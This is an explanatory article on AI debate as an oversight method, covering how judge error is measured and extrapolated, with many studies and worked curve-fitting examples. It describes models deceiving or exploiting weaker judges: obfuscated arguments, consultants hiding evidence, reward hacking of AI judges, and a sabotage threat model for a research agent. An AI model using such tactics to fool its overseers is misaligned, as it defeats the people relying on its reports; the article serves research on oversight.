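# Extrapolating AI debate error from easier questions and smaller capability gaps

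## What is debate error, and why would anyone extrapolate it?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks one. Debate is mainly intended for training, where the judge's verdict serves as the reward, so a system should learn to give answers that hold up against an opponent's arguments. Judges sometimes pick the wrong answer, and researchers can count these errors only on questions whose answers they already know. To estimate the judge's error on the questions debate is meant for, which nobody can check, researchers measure how the error changes as questions get harder or debaters get stronger, fit a trend, and extend it past the last measurement.

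### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, and neither gains by letting the other's falsehood pass.

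Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to weigh this last point in dispute, not beaches, prices and February temperatures. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end. One game between strong players is therefore evidence about which opening was better.

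They also gave a mathematical version in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Such a judge can handle the class of problems called NP by checking one proposed answer, but by judging a debate between perfect players it can handle PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of reasonable length and is widely believed to be far larger than NP. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

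With real debaters, debate depends on a hope that Irving and colleagues stated as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They called this an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. The claim also depends on the debaters being well matched, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute, so most experiments use the same model on both sides.

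Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images when an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. On the other hand, the liar could try all nine false digits on each image, and the honest debater lost if any of them succeeded. Later studies reused this test's way of giving debaters an advantage over the judge. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so the researchers could not easily arrange for debaters who think better than the judge. Instead, they created an information asymmetry by showing the debaters something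 the judge could not see.

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and call them the honest and dishonest debaters. These labels describe the side each debater has to argue, so an "honest" debater may not know that its answer is correct.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

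The debate error rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the wrong answer, or one minus the judge's accuracy. With two answers to choose from, a judge who flips a coin errs half the time, so a judge with an error rate above one half would do better by flipping a coin.

A debate error rate applies to a particular combination of questions, debaters, judge and rules, and it changes a great deal when one of these changes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges without expertise were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after, so their error rate after debate was about 42%. With the same debater and GPT-5.2 as the judge, the error rate fell from about 15% to under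 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, it rose from about 15% to 21%, although that rise could be due to chance.

Debate's error rate therefore needs to be compared with those of other methods. One is direct question-answering, in which the judge answers alone. The other is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer and the judge may question it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to imitate a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the people giving it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but they warned that a consultant who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline. Their results against direct question-answering were mixed. In the experiment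 by Carro and colleagues, consultancy barely changed human accuracy, which was 51% before and 49% after.

An experimenter needs an answer key to mark any verdict wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and used the answer key only to monitor training. In the runs without an opposing debater, the reward from the judge kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Without the key, an experimenter would have seen only the rising reward and could not have told when to stop. Kenton and Janzer's team also point out that if answer keys existed for the tasks that matter, developers would train on them directly and would not need a judge.

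So researchers measure debate error on questions that are too hard for the judge but whose answers have been settled by experts, by computation or by a text the judge cannot see. These questions may not be typical. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warned in its alignment team's 2025 research agenda that tasks people can easily oversee might be unusually favourable to methods like debate, and so might hide how those methods fail. If so, testing more questions of the same kind will not reveal those failures.

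### Harder questions and wider gaps

An experimenter can go beyond the tested range by giving the same models harder questions, or by keeping the questions fixed and widening the capability gap with stronger debaters or a weaker judge. Work on widening the gap is more explicit about its aims. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes correlating a protocol's measured performance with the capability of its models, to extrapolate to more capable ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models how likely oversight is to succeed, given how capable the overseer is and how capable the overseen system is, using skill ratings inferred from wins and losses.

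Question difficulty and capability gaps affect debate error differently, because a hard enough question is too hard for the debaters as well as the judge. If neither debater can solve a mathematics question, the honest debater, who has been assigned the true answer, has no better grounds for it than its opponent has for the false one. The error rate should then drift toward 50%, however good debate is as a method. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters in this position would admit ignorance, and that judges would reward them when they could justify it. They thought honest ignorance was fine, whereas successful lies could be disastrous. Experiments that assign sides and force a choice between the answers remove the option of admitting ignorance, so an error rate near 50% on very hard questions mixes harmless ignorance with successful lies.

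When the capability gap is wide but the debaters can answer the question, only the judge lacks the knowledge needed for a correct verdict. The debate contains that knowledge, but the judge may not pick it up. Strengthening both debaters makes the honest one better at exposing errors and the dishonest one better at planting them. Either effect could be larger, so debate error could fall as the gap widens. That would be very encouraging for debate, so the direction of the trend matters as well as its steepness. For question difficulty, we would naturally expect the error rate to rise.

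Question difficulty and the capability gap are hard to separate in practice. As questions get harder for a fixed set of models, the judge begins to fail while the debaters can still answer, so the effective gap widens. Later the debaters begin to fail too, and the gap closes again because neither they nor the judge can answer. A single smooth curve of error against difficulty could run through both stages. A general measure of the gap, such as the difference between two models' benchmark scores, will miss these changes because it is the same for every question.

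The type of capability gap matters too. A short quotation can often correct a judge who hasn't seen a document, but a judge who can't follow the reasoning may stay confused even with all the facts. For this reason, Kenton and Siegel's team widened their study beyond tasks with hidden texts. They expected superhuman systems to differ from people in factual knowledge, mathematical and logical reasoning, and creativity. The cases that motivate extrapolation, such as a system doing research that its supervisors can't evaluate, involve both harder questions and larger capability gaps than the experiments do.

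### A flaw that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even though both may know the conclusion is false. Suppose a builder promises to finish a renovation by Christmas and produces a schedule of six hundred tasks, listing how long each takes and which others it depends on. A rival builder knows from experience that jobs like this take a year, and the first builder privately knows it too. But each line of the schedule looks reasonable, and neither builder could find the few mistaken dependencies without weeks of work. The rival can only tell the homeowner that something in the schedule must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in December 2020, after dishonest debaters in their experiments with human players found that they could often build such arguments.

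This defeats the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, even when the debaters use no rhetorical tricks. If confident prose sways a judge, an opponent can correct the judge by pointing to the false sentence, but here the opponent has no such sentence to point to.

The verdict does not show why the judge erred. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, so a judge who checks one will most likely find nothing wrong, just as when an honest debater defends a long, true argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge sees much the same thing in both cases, a complicated argument with one debater who thinks a flaw is improbable and another who thinks it is probable. An experimenter with an answer key counts the dishonest debater's win as an error, along with errors by judges who misread a sentence or lost patience, while an experimenter without a key records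 an ordinary win. An error rate can therefore include obfuscated arguments without anyone knowing, and a low rate does not show that debaters could not build them if they tried. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about a newer protocol, Irving wrote that the experiments since the original work had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Why a safety argument needs the number

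The clearest statement of what a bound on mistakes would be good for comes from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger they consider is sabotage, for instance faked results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps twelve hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human labor, and sends out something like a research paper. Then the operators reset the datacenter. A developer making this case would have to defend four claims:

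1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. At that level of play, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate stays below a slightly larger bound, ε, because debate training continues throughout.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on the error rate, ε. Buhl and colleagues let Z stand for the smallest number of bad actions that would amount to effective sabotage, and ask how likely the agent is to take that many before the reset. In an invented example, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and sabotage needs 50 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, the expected count is 10, and if errors are independent the agent will practically never reach 50. At 5%, the expected count is 50, and the agent reaches it in about half of all runs. An extrapolation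 that underestimated ε by a factor of five would therefore invalidate the safety argument in this example.

Errors are tolerable only in what Buhl and colleagues, following Christiano, call a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. They sketch a bound on the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system, which is at most of the order of ρk√T + ρε′T. Here ρ is the most damage one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining corrects the system, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. Retraining keeps the first term small enough that, as decisions accumulate, the bound on the average loss per decision approaches ρε′. Further deployment doesn't reduce this remaining loss, because it depends on the error rate left by debate training.

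A low average error rate is less reassuring if the model can choose when to fail. UK AISI's agenda notes that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly scattered, whereas in the worst case the model controls where they fall. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al.) guards against part of this by assuming that every error has the worst possible consequence. But a low rate over many runs gives little assurance about a single run in which the model makes all its errors. In a comment on the paper's forum version, one of its authors conceded to a critic that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part.

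The fraction ε′ also differs from the debate error rate. It measures wrong outputs by a trained agent, while the debate error rate measures wrong verdicts by a judge. Training should average out a judge's random errors, but systematic errors teach the agent which false claims are rewarded. Two judges with the same measured error rate of 10% could therefore produce very different agents. Kenton and Siegel's team acknowledge a related gap in their work, which is that the theory's promise of accurate supervision applies only to debaters trained to convergence, and they measured untrained debaters as a proxy.

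For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues want a proof that debate reproduces the result of a much larger computation, one that expands every branch of the argument tree and puts each to a judge. They also want reasons to think that this computation finds the truth. They do not propose to estimate ε′ from a fitted curve. To test whether the human judges are reliable, they suggest trial debates in fields like mathematics, checked against known answers, but they note that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. Extrapolation is an attempt to estimate debate error in those fields from results in fields where the answers can be checked.

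One of Buhl and colleagues' key assumptions is that there are no obfuscated arguments. If such arguments win debates, the verdict no longer matches what the full tree would have shown, and the second claim fails. To rule them out, Buhl and colleagues relied on the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). One debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. The first must then show where those probabilities are wrong, which it cannot do if it does not know where its own flaw lies. The protocol can establish a true answer only if some argument for it is stable, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Its guarantee is average-case, but Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since proved a worst-case guarantee, which holds for each individual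 question, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, using a new protocol for the same class of stable problems. It is still not known how many of the questions that matter have stable arguments. Where none exists, prover-estimator debate rejects the claim even if it is true, which Buhl and colleagues count as a loss of usefulness and not of safety.

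## How is an error trend fitted and extended beyond the data?

To fit a trend in debate error, a researcher first chooses a measure for the horizontal axis, either of the capability gap or of question difficulty (for instance, the share of models that solve a question unaided). The researcher then sorts the debates into bands by that measure, counts the judge's mistakes in each band, chooses a curve to fit and extend, and attaches an interval to the resulting estimate. Counting the mistakes is routine, but choosing the measure and the curve takes judgment, and the data are often not enough to decide between the options.

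### Ratings from wins and losses

Several debate studies measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players have ratings E1 and E2, the first player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

If one debater is rated 1,200 and the other 1,000, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316. The stronger debater should win 1/1.316 of the time, or about 76%. With a lead of 400 points, it should win 91%. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating doesn't change the predictions. Researchers estimate the ratings by finding the set whose predicted win rates come closest to the observed ones.

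Ratings from different studies are not on one scale, because the 400 in the formula is a chess convention that not every study follows. Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept it when they rated language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Kenton and colleagues used a similar method in their 2024 study of weak judges but divided by 500. A debater who wins 76% of the time is therefore 200 points ahead on the first scale and 250 on the second.

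Multiplying by 0.8 corrects for the divisor, but the two studies' ratings differ in other ways. Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1 at zero and took their ratings from debates about science-fiction stories, mostly with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The ratings changed when they changed the judge. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used only opening statements, on a mix of tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge. GPT-3.5's rating in that study was lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because the judge favored its own model family. So we can't plot a 100-point gap from one study on the same axis as a 100-point gap from the other.

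The ratings may come from different kinds of contest. Khan and colleagues had debaters compete for the judge's vote, and gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for the incorrect one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the difference between these two ratings implies an error rate. If the honest side is 200 points ahead, the judge should err about 24% of the time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the debaters instead compete against the judge, which wins by picking the right answer and loses by picking the wrong one.

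### Four measures of the capability gap

The easiest measure to obtain is a rating from a public leaderboard. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Nearly every well-known model has such a rating, but people may vote for a pleasant style as well as for ability, as the paper acknowledges. Leaderboards also rate only models, so they can't measure the gap between a debater and a human judge. Carro and colleagues used leaderboards to check that their debater was ahead of all their AI judges, and could also say that the gap was widest for people and small open models. These comparisons show that the judges are weaker than the debater but not by how much, so the gap can't be plotted.

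Solo solve rates measure the capability gap in a way that is closer to the task than a general ranking. The debater and the judge each answer the questions alone, and the researcher subtracts one score from the other. This works for people too, and the result can contradict a general ranking. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the supposedly weaker judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems alone. The larger model they were training started slightly below that and overtook the judge soon afterward.

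Khan and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no answer key, so they proposed persuasiveness, which is how often a debater wins the judge's vote against other debaters. But persuasiveness only compares debaters with one another, so it doesn't measure how much less capable the judge is than they are. It also counts a vote won by misleading the judge the same as one won by informing it.

The last measure is skill at judging a proposed answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decide whether it was right. The judge's score averages how well it recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones. Two of the five debater-judge pairings, both on programming problems, had almost the same gap in solo solve rates (8.5 and 8.7 percentage points).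 Debate raised the judge's score by 14 points over consultancy in one of these pairings (7 points with a simpler prompt) but had no detectable effect in the other.

The two pairings differed in the critic's own ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, which was better than the judge's where debate helped and no better where it didn't. The same difference separated the three successes from the two failures across all five pairings. This makes sense, since a critic that is no better than the judge at checking answers can offer the judge little help. But five pairings are few, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their test does not translate cleanly to debates with assigned sides.

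The capability gap may also be the wrong variable to plot error against. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, with fixed AI judges supplying the reward and no debate. In one preplanned comparison, a judge with a long lead over the model it graded was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a shorter lead. Across 12 pairings, how thoroughly the model fooled the judge had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's own skill and only −0.30 with the gap. Twelve pairings were too few to establish whether the judge's skill or the gap explains the results, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they graded, whereas debate is meant for the reverse situation. If the same pattern holds for debate, two judges with equal gaps could have quite different error rates, and a curve plotted against the gap alone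 would average over that difference.

To extend the trend to questions that nobody can check, researchers also need a measure of the capability gap that works on those questions. Solo solve rates and judging skill don't work there because both require an answer key. Leaderboard ratings and persuasiveness don't have this problem, but they are cruder measures. This seems to me a serious difficulty, and fitting a better curve wouldn't solve it.

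### Counting errors in bands

Wide bands mix quite different cases, but narrow bands contain few debates, so their error rates are noisy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for this noise. If a share p of n independent answers is wrong, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For 25 mistakes in 500 debates, the error rate is 5% and the standard error is about 0.97 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 3.1% to 6.9%.

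The formula fails when questions come in related groups. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about each text, and a judge who misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong. On one such test, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Repeated judgments cause a similar problem. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues mostly asked the judge each question twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and averaged each pair of judgments before computing error bars.

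Low error rates are also hard to estimate from small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the textbook interval becomes erratic when a rate is close to 0 or 1. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* drew 20 questions from each of four debate datasets. A judge with a true error rate of 5% makes no mistakes on 20 questions more than a third of the time, and the textbook formula then gives an error rate of zero, plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0 to about 16%. In its simulations, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

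### Three curves through the same points

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a judge errs in 5% of debates at a gap of 100 rating points, 8% at 200 and 12.5% at 300, with 500 debates at each gap. We want to estimate the error rate at a gap of 600.

The error rises by 7.5 percentage points between gaps of 100 and 300, or 3.75 points per hundred. The best-fitting straight line has this slope and passes through the average error, 8.5%, at a gap of 200. A gap of 600 is 400 larger, so the estimate is 8.5 + 4 × 3.75 = 23.5%.

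An **ordinary logistic curve** is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 100%, and each equal step along it multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor. The measured odds are 1 to 19, 1 to 11.5 and 1 to 7, so the factor is about 1.65 per hundred points. Three more hundred-point steps from 1 to 7 give odds of 0.143 × 1.65³, or about 0.64, which is an error rate of 0.64/1.64, or 39%.

A **logistic curve capped at 50%** has the same shape as an ordinary logistic curve but levels off at 50% instead of 100%. Doubling the measured errors, to 10%, 16% and 25%, raises the cap to 100%, so the ordinary method applies. The odds are then 1 to 9, 1 to 5.25 and 1 to 3, which grow by a factor of about 1.73 per step. Three more steps give odds of 0.333 × 1.73³, or about 1.73, which corresponds to 63%. Halving that to undo the doubling gives an error of about 32%.

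| | Error at 100 | Error at 200 | Error at 300 | Estimate at 600 | 95% interval at 600, from sampling noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured (invented) | 5.0% | 8.0% | 12.5% | | |
| Straight line | 4.8% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 16% to 31% |
| Logistic, capped at 50% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 32% | 19% to 41% |
| Ordinary logistic | 5.0% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 39% | 20% to 62% |

Every curve comes within half a percentage point of every measurement. The sampling errors are 1 to 1.5 points, so these debates are not enough to choose between the curves. Yet the curves' estimates at 600 differ by more than 15 points.

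Sampling noise also grows with distance from the data, and the choice of curve affects how uncertain the estimate looks. At a gap of 600, the straight line has a standard error of about 3.8 points and gives an interval of 16% to 31%, which excludes the best estimates from both of the other curves. The ordinary logistic curve, fitted to the same debates, gives an interval nearly three times as wide.

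Running 50,000 debates in each band, with the same error rates, would shrink the intervals to about 23–24%, 30–33% and 37–41%, and they would no longer overlap. That much data would rule out the straight line but could not distinguish between the two logistic curves, which differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point throughout the tested range.

### Is 50% a ceiling?

The two logistic curves differ in the error they predict for a badly outmatched judge. The capped curve is right if such a judge can do no worse than guess between the two answers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* projects a similar pattern for debate, with the judge's success rate converging to about 50%.

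But a judge who believes false arguments can do worse than guessing. If the dishonest debater can reliably make the wrong answer look better, the error rate can approach 100%, even with only two answers to choose from. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were wrong more often than right even before they read a debate. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, critics with no word limit learned to win on almost all prompts, whether or not the solution they attacked was correct. If about two-thirds of the solutions were correct, roughly the level at which the main runs started, the judge was wrong about most of the solutions. Seven of Wang's eight judges ended up accepting more than three-quarters of wrong answers. That figure isn't a debate error rate, because it leaves out the correct answers, but these judges clearly did worse than chance on the wrong ones.

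In consultancy, 50% can be a real limit on judge accuracy. When Khan and colleagues fitted a line to judge accuracy against the consultant's win rate, they added an unmeasured point at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate. This was legitimate because their consultant argued for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right half the time. Debate has no such fixed point, because a debater facing its own copy wins half its debates on average however often the judge is wrong.

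Researchers who model the judge's wins with the Elo formula are choosing the ordinary logistic curve, perhaps without meaning to. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten, and the judge's error rate is not capped at 50%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* applies the formula to debate-specific ratings and uses a separate piecewise-linear model to connect those ratings to the leaderboard.

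### Testing a curve, and what the interval leaves out

A common way to choose a curve is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit but adds a penalty for every adjustable parameter. Lower values are better, but with few data points the values for different curves can be almost equal. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares curves fitted to the best scores over time on AI benchmarks. For the seven data points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the AIC was 25.9 for a logistic curve, 26.1 for a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and 27.0 for a straight line. These differences are too small to mean much, though the logistic curve levels off at 94% and the line eventually passes 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries a line cut off at 0 and 100%, which removes the impossible values but does not show where the bend should be.

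A more demanding test is to hide the most extreme measurements, fit the curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this in all its plots. In the invented example, we could fit each curve to the first two bands and predict the third. The line gives 11%, the capped curve 12.3% and the ordinary logistic 12.6%. The measured value was 12.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points, so all three pass, because each is within one standard error. But predicting one step ahead is too easy a test when we want to extend the curves by three steps. Before trusting a forecast at twice the largest tested gap, we would want to see the same method predict accurately at twice a smaller gap.

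The choice of curve has caused a dispute about AI progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured the length of task that each model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. It fitted an exponential to these lengths, which doubled about every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on models released up to November 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Its steepest point was already in the past, so it flattens when extended forward, while the exponential keeps doubling. However, Ge and colleagues fitted the two curves by different criteria and checked them only against the data used for fitting. They wrote that the data alone could not rule out either view.

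Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for doubt about whether the fitted formula holds beyond the data. Debate researchers often compute them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from their own results and refitting the formula. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues did this 500 times for its Elo ratings, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* did it 200 times. Every repetition uses the same formula, so the interval reflects only chance variation in which results were sampled. It would not widen if the formula were wrong, or if error jumped abruptly just beyond the last band. This matters most when the estimate lies outside the data. The models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* span 274 leaderboard points, and its projections at a gap of 400 depend on the fitted lines continuing without leveling off.

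A more cautious researcher would report the predictions of every curve that the data can't rule out. For the invented judge with 500 debates per band, the predicted error rate at a gap of 600 would be between 16% and 62%.

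## What did the 2024 studies find as debaters grew stronger?

In 2024, two teams plotted judge accuracy against the ratings of language-model debaters. Khan and colleagues found that debate error fell as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent fall, mainly where the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

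Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long texts. They used its science-fiction stories, which date mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s and have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). To get questions that were hard but fair, the team kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the text had. The debaters could read the story. The judge, who could not, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

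Each debate had three rounds. In each round, the two debaters each wrote up to 150 words at the same time and could quote the story. A simple program compared every quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those. A consultant had 300 words per round, so that the judge read about as much in both protocols. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played both the debaters and the model judge.

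| Judge accuracy | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

Compared with no help, debate cut the error rate by 28 percentage points for both model and human judges, from 52% to 24% for the model and from 40% to 12% for people. The people had little room left to improve. The 89% comes from readers in the original QuALITY study, who answered a broader set of hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expected people with the text to do at least that well on their questions. Their 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts across all the protocols, but on only 47 questions, so the human figures are less certain than 953 independent verdicts would make them.

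### Twenty debaters in a tournament

These accuracies describe a single strong debater. To find a trend, Khan and colleagues needed debaters of many different strengths, and they made 20 of them from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They strengthened the models in two ways, without any further training:

- **Best-of-N sampling.** The debater drafts N arguments. A second model, which has not read the story, scores how strongly each draft would incline it toward the debater's answer, and the debater uses the draft with the highest score. N went up to 32.
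- **Critique and refinement.** A critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft. A scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument in response.

GPT-4-Turbo was both the scoring model and the main judge, so best-of-N sampling selected arguments for their appeal to that judge. One might have expected this to reward tricks.

The 20 debaters then met in a Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players with similar records. Over four rounds and 40 pairings, each pair argued 291 questions from both sides. Khan and colleagues computed Elo ratings from the win rates. They then had each debater face a copy of itself on 400 different questions to measure the judge's accuracy with that debater.

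Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judge accuracy also had a strong positive correlation with debaters' overall ratings.

The human judges' mistakes suggest why better debaters would help the honest side more. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 mistakes and often found several causes for one mistake. In 67% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a passage that settled the question, but the honest debater never used it. A stronger debater is more likely to find such a passage, while even a strong dishonest debater can't find a verified quotation that isn't in the story. In a separate test, model judges did much better when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue in their own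 words, so the freedom to argue helped the dishonest side.

The trend depends on the judge being able to trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Their analysis also suggests that the trend should level off at some point, because better quotations would not help much in some of the debates that were judged wrongly. In 26% of those debates the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text.

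The strongest debaters tested already look nearly equal. GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 drafts won 50.5% of the time against the version choosing from 32, and 50.4% of the time against the version choosing from eight. An extrapolation to stronger debaters would start from this cluster.

The ratings depended heavily on the judge. Claude 2.1 with critique and refinement beat plain GPT-3.5-Turbo 86.5% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but 70.5% of the time when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. Those win rates alone would put the two debaters about 320 rating points apart with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 150 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy rose as debaters grew stronger with all three model judges that Khan and colleagues tried, but the gain in accuracy per rating point measured with one judge would not apply to another.

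There is less evidence of a trend for human judges. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had an average rating of 141 across the model judges. Khan and colleagues also showed people debates by two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60. People were less accurate with both than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though these were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between the Claude version and GPT-4-Turbo. People therefore seem to judge more accurately when debaters are stronger, but their accuracy doesn't seem to rise at a steady rate with debater rating, at least when the ratings come from model judges.

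### Why stronger consultants misled the judge

Khan and colleagues applied the same methods to consultants, and judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Best-of-N sampling improved consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter, including through deception.

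An unopposed consultant can also win by leaving out evidence. In 74% of the consultancies that misled a human judge, the judge had failed to draw out key evidence that the consultant was avoiding. Asking more questions often didn't help, because a judge who gets no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is hiding some or none exists. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing passage.

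This comparison seems more informative than the debate trend alone. The models, stories and method of selecting persuasive arguments were the same, but accuracy rose with an opponent and fell without one, so the rise can't be a general benefit of more persuasive writing. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported a similar contrast with trained models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Accuracy improved with debaters trained to win, but they found no such relationship for consultants.

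### Nine tasks and four judges

Giving debaters text that the judge cannot see is an unusual kind of advantage, and Khan and colleagues had little success with debate without it. In early trials on ten standard benchmarks, they used GPT-4 for both debaters and the judge, and debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine. They also tried Claude 2 as a judge of GPT-4 debaters, which is closer to the intended use of debate, but on MMLU the debates did not improve on Claude 2's own answers.

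Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and about 5 million model calls in total. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not: QuALITY, questions about Wikipedia articles, and graduate-level science questions that came with an expert's explanation. Five "closed" tasks hid nothing from the judge and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation. The ninth task used college-level questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and the four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5.

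Debate beat consultancy throughout, but whether it beat the judge answering alone depended on the judge.

| Judge | Article hidden: debate compared with answering alone | Closed tasks: debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

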